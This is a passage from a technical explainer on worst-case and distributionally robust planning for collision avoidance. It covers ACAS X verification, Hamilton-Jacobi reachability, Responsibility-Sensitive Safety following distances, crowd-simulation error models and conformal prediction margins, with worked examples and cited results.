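ACAS X averages over the accelerations an intruder might choose. A designer who wants a guarantee for every encounter can keep the same backward calculation but must replace the average with the most harmful movement.

Let margin(*s*) be the amount by which state *s* satisfies the requirement, such as a robot's distance from the nearest walker minus the distance it must keep. A negative margin is a failure. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the largest margin the system can guarantee to keep throughout the next *k* steps. With no steps left, *V*₀(*s*) is just margin(*s*). For every larger *k*,

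*V*ₖ(*s*) = min{ margin(*s*), max over *a* of min over *θ* of *V*ₖ₋₁( *f*(*s*, *a*, *θ*) ) }.

In the max-min recursion, the designer finds the agent's most harmful reply *θ* to each action *a*, then picks the action whose worst reply does the least damage. If *V*ₖ(*s*) is positive, the system can stay safe for *k* steps against every move in the movement set. Designers who work with costs reverse the signs and get a min-max recursion. Dave and colleagues use that form, and score each run by its highest cost at any step instead of its total cost.

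The recursion uses no probabilities but otherwise works like the averaging one. For the corridor robot that can look again after one step, it gives a penalty of 3 for going on, whereas averaging gives 1.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

In the recursion, the agent picks *θ* after the system has picked *a*, so it can react to the action. Changing that order can change the answer completely. Take the sliding door that always covers one of two openings, and score 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it does not:

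- If the robot commits to an opening and the demon then moves the door, the guaranteed score is 0.
- If the demon sets the door and the robot can drive through before it moves again, the guaranteed score is 1.
- If both choose at the same moment and the robot tosses a coin that the demon can't see, the robot gets through half the time. When failed attempts cost nothing, five attempts are enough 97% of the time.

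The recursion gives the first answer, which is sensible for a person who can step sideways faster than the robot can cross a doorway, but far too pessimistic for a heavy door that takes ten seconds to slide. The designer should therefore consider the agent's reaction time when choosing the length of a time step.

A system that fixes all its actions in advance does even worse, because the agent can then choose its whole sequence of moves against a known plan. Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries*, criticise planners that estimate risk along fixed paths for the same reason. A fixed path can't respond to a pursuer, so these planners overestimate the risk and produce plans that are too cautious.

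The recursion also assumes that the system observes the full state. When it can't, Dave and colleagues replace the state with the set of states that fit what the system has observed so far. The system then guards against the worst state in that set as well as the worst next move. In one example, a defender repairs a wall five cells long while an attacker damages it from the other side, and the defender's reading of the attacker's position may be off by one row. Computing the best strategy for this small problem took between 19 seconds and 26 minutes, depending on the starting positions.

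Dave and colleagues then tracked the attacker on a coarser grid, which cut the computing time by between a third and a half. They simulated 5,000 runs of each strategy. The greatest damage was the same as before from four of the six starting positions and one unit higher from the other two. The attacker moved at random in these runs, so they may not have included the worst case.

### The states from which safety can be kept

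Vehicles don't take turns, so a designer may prefer a version of the recursion in continuous time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the other agent does. Let *V*(*s*, *T*) be the largest margin that the system can guarantee for the next *T* seconds. It starts at margin(*s*) when *T* is zero and then follows

∂*V*/∂*T* = min{ 0, max over *u* of min over *d* of ∇*V* · *f*(*s*, *u*, *d*) }.

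Here *u* is the system's control, *d* is the other agent's movement, *f* gives the rate of change of the state, and ∇*V* is the slope of *V*. ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which the guaranteed margin rises or falls as the state changes. The system chooses *u* to raise the margin, and the agent chooses *d* to lower it. As *T* grows, *V* falls in states where the agent can force the margin down and stays level where the system can hold it. The states where *V* remains positive are safe.

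A vertical encounter between two aircraft is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose both are flying level at the same altitude, and the ownship receives a single advisory to climb. The pilot responds after five seconds with an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of gravity. The intruder can accelerate up or down by at most *c* at any time, and only the vertical gap at closest approach counts. Its most harmful choice is to climb as hard as it can from the start. If the advisory comes *τ* seconds before closest approach, the guaranteed gap in feet is

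½ × 8 × (*τ* − 5)² − ½ × *c* × *τ*²,

or zero if this is negative. The table shows how early the advisory must come to guarantee 100 feet.

| Intruder's greatest acceleration *c* (feet per second squared) | Latest time for the advisory | Ownship's final climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 seconds before closest approach | 2,400 feet per minute |
| 3 | 16 seconds | 5,280 feet per minute |
| 6 | 40 seconds | 16,800 feet per minute |
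| 8 or more | No time is early enough | – |

Only the first row is realistic, because the strongest ACAS X advisory specifies 2,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft instead stop accelerating once they reach that rate, and *c* is 3, an intruder that climbs from the start ends up about 27 feet above the ownship, however early the advisory came. A single advisory therefore can't guarantee separation from this starting position, although a later reversal to a descent might.

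The random model's accelerations were of similar size but mostly cancelled, whereas the worst-case intruder keeps accelerating in one direction.

Most problems are too large to solve by hand. Vielmetti and colleagues note that Hamilton-Jacobi methods give rigorous guarantees against worst-case adversaries but become intractable when the state has many variables. With 100 grid values per variable, a robot and one walker on a flat floor need 100 million states, even if the designer tracks only their relative position and velocity. A second walker raises this to 10¹⁶. Dynamic programming that averages over possible movements has the same difficulty.

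### Proofs against a manoeuvring intruder

For ACAS X, researchers avoided such a grid by proving safety with algebra. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) started with an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advisory can't lead to an NMAC.

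For an advisory to climb, the calculation follows a pilot who does the least the advisory allows. The pilot accelerates at *a*, normally a quarter of gravity, until the climb rate relative to the intruder rises from *v* to the advised value *w*. The aircraft then holds that rate. After *t* seconds it has gained this much height relative to the intruder:

- before it reaches the advised rate, *v t* + ½ *a t*²;
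- afterwards, *w t* − (*w* − *v*)²/(2*a*).

The advisory is safe if, at every future moment, the aircraft on this path is more than 500 feet from the intruder horizontally or more than 100 feet above it. A pilot who climbs harder ends up higher, so the check covers every pilot who follows the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues also proved a version for pilots who respond late.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) let the intruder manoeuvre. They assume that a confused pilot may do something harmful even without wanting a collision. They say an earlier analysis of ACAS X was limited partly because it relied on the "implausible assumption" that the intruder follows a random walk.

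Their main models treat the encounter as a game with this order of play:

1. The system issues any advisory that passes the safety test.
2. The ownship's pilot chooses a vertical acceleration.
3. The intruder chooses a vertical acceleration between −*c* and *c*, and can change it as often as it likes before the ownship's pilot chooses again.

ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot's choice can't depend on how the intruder is accelerating. Cleaveland and colleagues solve this by adding *c*, the intruder's maximum acceleration, to the ownship's acceleration. The pilot accelerates at *a* + *c* until the ownship is climbing at the advised rate relative to the intruder, and then at *c*. Even if the intruder accelerates at *c* in the same direction, the relative acceleration is at least *a* in the first stage and never negative in the second. The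 ownship therefore gains height on the intruder at least as fast as it would if the intruder flew straight, and the formula for the safe region does not change.

The theorem states that if an encounter starts in the safe region and every advisory passes the test, the pilot always has a way to avoid an NMAC. Cleaveland and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

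The theorem assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly, that they close horizontally at a constant speed, and that the pilot responds at once. The ownship must also be able to accelerate at *a* + *c*. With *c* at 3 feet per second squared, this is about 11 feet per second squared, or a third of gravity. ACAS X assumes only a quarter of gravity for a pilot following a first advisory. The earlier proof covered every way of following the advisory, but this theorem shows only that a successful way of flying exists. A pilot who does only what the advisory requires may therefore not be covered by the guarantee when the intruder manoeuvres.

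The assumption about acceleration is harder to meet than it looks. The basic model limits each aircraft's acceleration but not its climb rate, so the pilot may have to keep accelerating throughout the encounter. The table of advisory times shows how quickly the required climb rates become unrealistic.

In another model, the intruder instead controls the closing speed, from zero to a stated maximum, and the safe region must remain safe at every speed in that range. The intruder can't turn round and chase the ownship. None of the seven models lets the intruder manoeuvre both vertically and horizontally.

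Cleaveland and colleagues say that requiring each advisory to be safe forever typically forces the system to give strong advisories too early and too often. Their last two models therefore require only that an advisory be "safeable", meaning that it is safe for a short time and some later advisory can then keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. This lets the system start with a mild instruction, such as "Do Not Climb", and strengthen or reverse it later.

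To prove this, Cleaveland and colleagues had to bound the ownship's movement from above as well as below, since a pilot who has climbed too far may not be able to reverse in time. This limits the intruder more tightly, because the ownship's upper acceleration limit must exceed *a* + 2*c*. With their usual upper limit of half gravity, *c* must be below an eighth of gravity, or about 4 feet per second squared.

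### Checking the real tables

ACAS X takes its advisories from a table of costs computed for random movement, so a proof about safe regions doesn't establish that its advice is safe. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared version 13 of the table with their safe regions for a straight-flying intruder. They called a grid point a counterexample if the table's advisory there failed the safety test.

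The full check covered 648 billion combinations of aircraft states and earlier advisories and took about eight days on ten computers. It counted a failure only if another advisory would have passed. The test of whether advisories stayed safe forever covered the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advisory in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

Most of these counterexamples were not errors. ACAS X often waits or gives a mild advisory first, which fails under a rule that forbids later corrections. When the team tested many of the counterexamples as encounters, the full system resolved many of them with later advisories. Under the safeable condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to respond.

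Some counterexamples did reveal bad advice. In one, the ownship was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute toward an intruder that was 600 feet higher and descending. The aircraft would have missed each other if both had kept going, but the table advised the ownship not to climb. Levelling off would have caused an NMAC unless a later advisory corrected it. The developers had found the same behaviour independently in simulations and were already changing it.

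In another case, both aircraft were descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and closing slowly. The table's advisory was for the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest later advisory could increase the descent rate only to 2,500 feet per minute, which was not enough to get clear, and by then it was too late to climb. An immediate advisory to climb would have worked. A search for the worst outcome can find such a case even if it is so rare that it might not appear in a million random encounters.

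The check covered only the grid points, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, so it did not verify the whole system. It also assumed perfect sensors. An advisory that fails the test may still be safe, because the safe regions leave out some safe situations.

Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for a manoeuvring intruder. Their formula is unchanged, so an advisory that passed the earlier test for an immediate response also satisfies their theorem, provided the pilot can supply the extra acceleration. Neither set of proofs gives a guarantee for a pilot who responds five seconds late to a manoeuvring intruder.

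### How hard can the car in front brake?

The value of *c* is a modelling choice, and so is every other limit in a worst-case requirement. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed in 2017, shows how much can depend on one such limit. One of its rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*),

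or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*f. The rule allows for a rear car that accelerates at up to *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at no less than *b*. The front car brakes at up to *B* without warning.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The safe distance is this total minus the front car's stopping distance.

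| Front car's hardest braking | Its stopping distance | Safe following distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres per second squared | 50 metres | 15.4 metres |
| 8 metres per second squared | 25 metres | 40.4 metres |
| It stops dead, for example by hitting a wall | 0 metres | 65.4 metres |

All three distances are worst-case answers, but the longest is four times the shortest. The distance computed for a braking limit of 4 is guaranteed to prevent a collision only if the front car brakes no harder than that. If the front car brakes at 8, the rear car hits it after about 2.2 seconds at a relative speed of nearly 12 metres per second, or 42 kilometres per hour.

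Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry, even when nobody brakes. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the required distance, a lane carries about 3,500 cars an hour with gaps of 15.4 metres, but only about 1,600 with gaps of 40.4 metres. Assuming that any car may stop instantly would reduce the flow further. A designer therefore has to decide which extreme events are rare enough to leave out, and that decision depends on probability, even though the formula contains no probabilities.

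### Two error models in a simulated crowd

The choice of worst case also affected travel times in a direct comparison by Forootaninia, Karamouzas and Narain, in *Uncertainty Models for TTC-Based Collision Avoidance*. Their simulated agents estimate the time until they would collide with each neighbour and push away more strongly as it gets shorter. The basic method assumes perfect sensors. Forootaninia and colleagues added two ways to allow for an error of up to *ε* in the relative velocity:

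- The isotropic model considers errors in every direction and takes the earliest possible collision. If the agents' relative position is *x*, their relative velocity is *v* and their combined radius is *r*, this happens at the smallest time *t* for which |*x* + *vt*| = *r* + *εt*.
- The adversarial model considers only one error, of size *ε*, that would send the agents straight toward each other.

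The names are somewhat misleading, because the isotropic model is the more conservative one. It protects against every error in the set rather than treating errors as random. A neighbour passing well to one side may still be on a collision course under some error in the set, even though an error pointing straight at the agent would make it pass in front. The isotropic model is triggered by every velocity that triggers the adversarial one, and by others too.

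Forootaninia and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each condition. To count collisions, they placed eight agents around a circle and had them cross to the opposite side. When the sensing error was white noise, no agents collided, even with the basic method, because the errors cancelled over time. When each error stayed constant throughout a run, the basic method failed even with small errors. The other two models prevented every collision as long as the errors stayed within *ε*, but began to fail above that. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

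To measure delay, they also simulated three agents meeting, two groups of 75 passing in a hallway, and four groups of 30 crossing. The table gives the mean travel times in seconds, with *ε* set to 0.2. The actual error was either zero or 0.2.

| Scene | Basic method, no error | Isotropic, no error | Isotropic, with error | Adversarial, no error | Adversarial, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
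| Three agents | 13.04 | 13.13 | 13.30 | 13.03 | 13.25 |
| Eight agents on a circle | 14.81 | 15.07 | 14.49 | 15.35 | 14.10 |
| Hallway | 56.17 | 67.23 | 70.98 | 58.97 | 63.06 |
| Crossing | 55.83 | 58.17 | 59.04 | 55.85 | 57.08 |

The extra caution added little to travel times in three of the scenes. But in the hallway, the isotropic model increased travel times by 20% and the adversarial model by 5%, even with perfect sensing. People walking through a crowd often form lanes, and Forootaninia and colleagues suggest that agents who keep too far apart may not.

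These results favour the adversarial model in practice, although the theory favours the isotropic one. Forootaninia and colleagues could prove only that the isotropic model prevents collisions between a single pair of agents when sensing is perfect. When the errors were white noise, the basic method had no collisions in this test, so either allowance would mostly have added delay.

### What a guarantee costs

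In the vertical encounter, the system must alert at least 16 seconds before closest approach to guarantee preventing an NMAC with an intruder whose acceleration is limited to 3 feet per second squared, even with no limit on climb rates. Under the random model, many alerts given that early are unnecessary, but the system would have to give them all to keep the guarantee.

On the ground, excessive caution blocks motion. Forootaninia and colleagues describe one agent meeting two coming the other way. Under ORCA, a widely used method that forbids any velocity leading to a predicted collision, the lone agent stands still until the other two have walked around it. Under the researchers' basic method, it keeps moving and steps toward a possible collision, because the step makes the conflict easier to resolve.

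Sometimes no policy can give the guarantee. In the check of the ACAS X table, no available advisory could satisfy the safe-forever test for 10 to 13 billion of the 196 billion combinations. Some of these are hopeless for any system, such as two aircraft at the same altitude that are already too close to manoeuvre. In others, the ownship may have a very good chance of escaping, but a pass-or-fail requirement doesn't help in choosing an action, because an action that fails against one movement in a trillion counts the same as one that fails against half of them. Using the margin instead favours the action with the least severe worst outcome, but still doesn't account for how likely that outcome is.

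In return, the designer doesn't have to estimate how likely each movement is. A worst-case policy allows for a walker who keeps going in one direction, a whole crowd that moves at once, and someone who has learned how the robot behaves.

For a slow machine that can stop, simple arithmetic may be enough to establish the guarantee. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, and nobody nearby moves faster than 2 metres per second. While it stops, the robot covers at most 0.5 metres and a person at most 1 metre. If it brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres, it will always be stationary before anyone touches it. In a quiet corridor, this means a few short stops. But in a crowd with one person per two square metres, an average of three or four people are within 1.5 metres, so the robot would hardly ever move.

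## Assumptions between random and worst case

A designer often knows roughly how people move but not the exact probabilities. The random-movement assumption requires a single distribution, and the worst-case assumption ignores any evidence about which moves are common. A compromise is to collect all the distributions that might be right into an ambiguity set and choose the policy with the best average result under whichever distribution in the set is worst for it. The fictitious adversary then chooses only the distribution, and people's moves are drawn from it at random.

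Distributionally robust control assumes that an adversary chooses the probability distribution of the agents' moves from a given set. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the random-movement assumption. If it contains every distribution over the agents' possible moves, the adversary can put all the probability on the most harmful move, which is the worst-case assumption.

### An uncertain share of aimed walkers

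In the corridor, the robot that had to commit at the start did better to take the detour when more than about 4.4% of walkers were heading for its cell. Suppose the designer can't measure that share but is confident that it is at most *ε*. Crossing gets worse as the share rises, so the worst case is a share of exactly *ε*, and the robot should cross only if *ε* is below about 4.4%. If *ε* is 3%, crossing has an average penalty of 2.76, so the robot crosses. If *ε* is 10%, the average penalty rises to 4, so the robot takes the detour, which has a penalty of 3. If the robot can look again after one step, its average penalty is 1 + 2*ε*, which never exceeds 3, so the designer doesn't need to choose a value for *ε*.

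The designer must also decide how often the adversary may change the odds. Suppose a walker starts in the cell that the robot will enter at step 2. At each step, the walker stays put with probability 1/3, moves left with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise moves right. A collision happens if the walker is in that cell after two steps. If the odds are unknown but constant, the probability of a collision is at most 33%. If the adversary can reset the odds after seeing the first step, it can give a walker that has moved a 1/2 chance of moving back, and the maximum rises to 44%.

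The usual backward calculation gives the 44% answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, say that this calculation is exact when the distribution can change at every step, and cautious when it is unknown but fixed. They accept the extra caution because assuming a fixed distribution would link all the steps into one problem too large to solve.

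### Robust dynamic programming for aircraft

Dynamic programming needs only a small change to handle a short list of possible models. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the transition probabilities under each model, the recursion becomes

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of max over *i* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ].

For each action, the computer calculates the average cost under each model and keeps the highest. It then picks the action whose highest average cost is lowest.

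Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried this on their aircraft problem in 2011, with three white-noise models whose accelerations had standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. Which model is most harmful depends on the situation, and it is not always the noisiest. The table gives the chance that two aircraft flying level 20 seconds before closest approach will pass within 100 feet vertically if neither crew receives an advisory.

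| Present vertical gap | Noise of 4 | Noise of 6 | Noise of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 500 feet | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 feet | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

Aircraft at the same altitude are in most danger if they fly steadily, because random accelerations would probably separate them, while aircraft 1,000 feet apart are in danger only if they move about a lot. The most harmful noise level therefore depends on the state, so the robust recursion can produce a policy that differs from the best policy for any single noise level.

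Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the policies on encounters from a model they had not used in the optimisation. The model was based on nine months of radar recordings. It linked sixteen variables, including airspace class, aircraft type and initial speed, and described how turn rates and vertical rates change over time.

| Logic | Cost of an alert | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert |
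|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 0.0113 | 0.929 |
| Ordinary dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.000875 | 0.932 |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.000295 | 0.963 |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.10 | 0.0029 | 0.831 |

These encounters were far more dangerous than ordinary flying, so the figures are useful only for comparing the policies. With the same penalty per alert, the robust policy had a third as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as the ordinary one. In 100,000 encounters, it would give about 3,100 more alerts and prevent 58 more NMACs, or one for every 53 extra alerts. The penalties treat 100 alerts as equal to one NMAC, so the extra alerts are worthwhile by the designers' own standard.

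The comparison also somewhat favors the ordinary policy, because its row shows the lowest NMAC rate that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found among the noise levels they tried. A designer wouldn't know in advance which noise level would give that rate.

In the last row, which uses the higher alert cost, the robust policy gave about 10% fewer alerts than TCAS, as the report says. But the table shows NMACs falling by a factor of 3.9, while the report suggests a tenfold reduction.

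The high noise levels may have helped because white noise at lower levels rarely carries an intruder as far as a steady manoeuvre does. An intruder that holds an acceleration of 3 feet per second squared for 20 seconds moves 600 feet from its expected path. A white-noise intruder gets that far only about 0.01% of the time with a noise level of 3, but 15% of the time with a noise level of 8. A policy that allows for the higher level is therefore better prepared for steady manoeuvres, even though none of the three models describes them.

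### Interval probabilities

The designer can give each move a range of probabilities instead of listing models. The adversary's best choice is then easy to compute. The adversary first gives every move its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most harmful move until that move reaches its upper limit, then to the next most harmful, and so on.

If each of the corridor walker's three moves has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, the lower limits add up to 0.9. In the worst case, the remaining 0.1 goes to the step toward the robot's cell, raising that step's probability to 0.4. Two such steps then have a probability of 0.16, and the average penalty for crossing is 3.2. The robot should therefore take the detour, even though the designer knows every probability to within 0.1.

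*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) also uses probability intervals, to model an aircraft that must reach its target while staying 400 feet from an intruder in either direction. The aircraft can observe the intruder's position only to within 300 feet, and the pilot is responsive with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction is between 0.4 and 0.6 in the version of the model with the narrowest interval, and between 0.2 and 0.8 in the version with the widest.

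Cubuktepe and colleagues applied the policy computed for the narrowest interval to the widest, where it guaranteed success with a probability of only 0.55. They compare this with policies computed for each interval, which reportedly guarantee 0.997 for the widest interval, 0.976 for the middle one and 0.76 for the narrowest. These results are probably printed in the wrong order, because a policy that guarantees 0.997 over the widest interval must guarantee at least as much over a narrower one inside it. If the correct order is the reverse, the policy computed for the widest interval guarantees 0.76, and assuming too narrow an interval lowered the guarantee by 21 percentage points. If the printed order is right, the loss was 45 points, and the algorithm failed to find a much better policy for the narrowest interval.

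A second test from the same paper does not have this problem. A spacecraft had to complete an orbit without coming close to other objects, and could switch to a nearby orbit to avoid them. The probabilities of switching successfully and of locating the objects correctly were somewhere between 0.50 and 0.95. Policies computed for fixed probabilities worked well when those probabilities held, but the chance of a close encounter rose by as much as 60 percentage points when the adversary could choose any values in the interval. The robust policies took about ten times as long to compute.

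### Sets built from recorded movements

A designer who has recorded movements can start from the distribution that gives each recorded move its observed frequency. The ambiguity set can then contain every distribution within a certain distance of that one. Chen and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

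In the corridor, moving probability from standing still to stepping toward the robot's cell shifts it by one cell, and moving it from stepping away to stepping toward shifts it by two. Suppose each move has a frequency of 1/3 in the records, and the designer allows distributions within a radius *θ* of these frequencies. The adversary starts with the probability of standing still, because shifting it uses less of the radius per unit of probability moved.

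| Radius *θ* | Highest probability of a step toward the cell | Probability of a collision | Average penalty for crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 2.22 | Cross |
| 0.05 | 38% | 15% | 2.94 | Cross |
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 3.76 | Detour |
| 0.33 | 67% | 44% | 8.89 | Detour |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 20 | Detour |

The top row is the random-movement assumption, and the bottom row is the worst case. The decision changes at a radius of about 0.054, which means roughly one step in 19 changes from a pause to a step toward the cell.

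A computer can't check every distribution in the set, because there are infinitely many. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a known result that replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number, *λ*. Let *v*(*x*) be the probability of success that the system can guarantee from state *x*, and *v*′ the same probability with one step fewer left. When the system is in a safe state and has not yet reached its goal,

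*v*(*x*) = max over *u* and *λ* ≥ 0 of { −*λθ* + Σ *p*ᵢ min over *w* of [ *v*′( *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ) + *λ* · distance(*w*, *w*ᵢ) ] }.

Here *w*ᵢ is a recorded move with frequency *p*ᵢ. The adversary may replace it with any move *w*, with a penalty of *λ* for each unit of distance between them. A larger *λ* discourages changes, and the term −*λθ* accounts for the changes that the radius allows.

To see how the formula works, suppose the walker is one cell away, one step remains and the robot keeps going. Take *θ* = 0.05 and *λ* = 1, which is the best value of *λ* here. A recorded step toward the cell means a collision, so it contributes 0. For a recorded pause, the adversary can leave the walker safe, which gives 1, or cause a collision, which gives 0 plus a penalty of 1, so the contribution is 1 either way. For a recorded step away, causing a collision would add a penalty of 2, so the adversary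 leaves the step unchanged and it contributes 1. The average is 2/3, and subtracting 0.05 leaves a 61.7% chance of avoiding a collision, which matches the 38% chance of a collision in the table.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on heating a room instead of avoiding a moving agent. The controller had to bring the temperature into a narrow band within 12 steps, without leaving a wider safe range, with at least 90% probability. A random disturbance of up to 0.12 degrees acted at every step, and the controller was given only a few samples from its distribution. The team repeated each experiment 100 times and scored each policy on its performance from its worst starting temperature.

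| Samples | Radius | Average success, samples alone | Average success, robust policy | Policies reaching 90%, samples alone | Policies reaching 90%, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 66.2% | 95.7% | 54 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 66 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 88.8% | 95.7% | 68 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 89.5% | 95.8% | 74 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 93.0% | 95.8% | 86 | 100 |

A small sampling error could make a policy that relied on the samples alone fail often. One such policy succeeded only 35% of the time when the average of its five samples was 0.047 degrees too high. Robustness had almost no downside in this problem, since nearly every successful robust policy was also the best possible under the true distribution. That is unlikely to hold for a robot in a crowd, where extra caution usually causes delay.

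The policies succeeded even in runs that the guarantee did not cover. The guarantee applies only if the true distribution lies within the radius, and Chen and colleagues set the radii by hand. With 40 samples of this disturbance, the observed frequencies are typically about 0.012 away from the true distribution, more than twice the radius of 0.005, so most of those runs had no guarantee. A designer who needs the guarantee would have to use a larger radius.

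In another of their examples, a system had to stay in a safe region for 40 steps with a probability of at least 90%, again with only five samples. The policy succeeded in 99.3% of 10,000 trials with a radius of 0.1, and in 91.8% with a radius of 0.01. Solving the recursion directly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Chen and colleagues offer a faster method for safety requirements, which gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe instead of the exact value.

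### Ordinary speed with a limit on harm

A designer may want to prepare for unusual odds when safety is at stake but plan travel time around a normal day. In *Stochastic Control with Distributionally Robust Constraints for Cyber-Physical Systems Vulnerable to Attacks*, Venkatesh, Dave and colleagues (2023) minimise the average cost under the ordinary distribution and separately limit the average damage under the most harmful distribution in the ambiguity set.

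The test used a four-by-four grid with a destination cell and a trap cell. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. Under attack, the probability of moving in the chosen direction could fall to 0.7, and the slips could all go to one side. The disturbance was the agent's own unreliable movement, not a second agent, but the calculation would be the same for a pedestrian whose movement probabilities were uncertain.

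Venkatesh and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each of two starting cells and counted visits to the trap.

| Distributions allowed for in the safety limit | Visits from one start | Visits from the other start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary distribution | 764 | 363 |
| The ambiguity set | 497 | 250 |
| Every distribution | 35 | 10 |

Planning with the ambiguity set cut visits to the trap by about a third, while allowing for every distribution cut them by more than 95%. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the agent using the ambiguity set reached its destination as quickly as the agent planning for ordinary slips and sooner than the most cautious agent, but they don't give travel times. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding the trap might well prefer the most cautious policy. The simulations drew each attack at random from the set, so they did not measure how often the agent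 would enter the trap under the most harmful attack.

### Leaving out unlikely actions

An ambiguity set doesn't require predicting what a particular agent will do, but there are often useful clues. A person who has walked steadily toward a door for five seconds will probably continue. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses such clues to shrink the set of possible movements, then plans for every movement that remains.

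Bansal and colleagues' robot updates the probabilities of a list of the person's possible goals, as many planners do. It uses them to divide the person's possible actions into likely and unlikely ones, with a threshold set by the designer. It then computes every position the person could reach through likely actions, and plans a path that avoids them all. Bansal and colleagues describe this as treating the likely actions as equally probable, but the calculation doesn't average over them, so the robot avoids a position even if only one sequence of likely actions leads there.

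In their running example, a person walks at constant speed in a direction that follows a bell curve centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the designer leaves out directions less than a quarter as likely as the most likely one, the person may walk up to 75 degrees to either side of the goal. When the goal is far away, the positions reachable after a few seconds then cover about a third of the area they would cover if every direction were possible. As the threshold falls from a quarter to zero, the method becomes ordinary worst-case reachability.

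This gives some protection against the confident but wrong forecasts described earlier. Suppose the list contains two goals, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right, and the person walks straight between them. A planner may assign almost all the probability to the left goal. It would then predict a turn, and might send the robot through the space straight ahead. With a limit of 75 degrees, walking straight on remains a likely action, so the robot keeps that space clear. The method doesn't protect against movements beyond the limit, such as someone turning round to follow the robot.

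The method also accounts for how the forecast might change. The state includes the person's position and the probability of each goal, so the computer can work out how each action the person might take would change both. A designer can use this to calculate how long the robot may need to observe the person to identify their goal with confidence, and have it drive cautiously until then. Bansal and colleagues assume a single person whose position the robot can measure accurately. Each goal adds to what the computer must track, so a long list of goals takes a lot of computation.

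### Error bounds around a forecast

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a region that contains the true outcome with a stated probability. It works with any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. The designer sets aside some recorded runs that the predictor hasn't learned from, and follows these steps:

1. Run the predictor on each of these calibration runs and record its largest error.
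2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability *α*. With *n* runs, take the error whose position in the list is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Draw a margin of that size around every new forecast, and keep the system out of the resulting region.

With 99 calibration runs and *α* = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the largest error in a new run is equally likely to fall anywhere among the recorded ones, the chance that it exceeds this margin is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the forecast is poor, because a poor forecast produces a wider margin.

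The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run would be just as probable in any other order. Runs drawn independently from the same conditions are exchangeable. The guarantee is also an average over all such runs, so a margin that fails for 5% of walkers overall might fail for half of the children if few of the recorded walkers were children.

An agent that reacts to the system can break exchangeability. Suppose the designer records pedestrians crossing in front of a car that always brakes early, then uses margins based on those recordings to let the car drive closer. Pedestrians may now hesitate or jump back, which they seldom did in the recordings, so the designer can no longer use the old errors to estimate how large the new ones will be.

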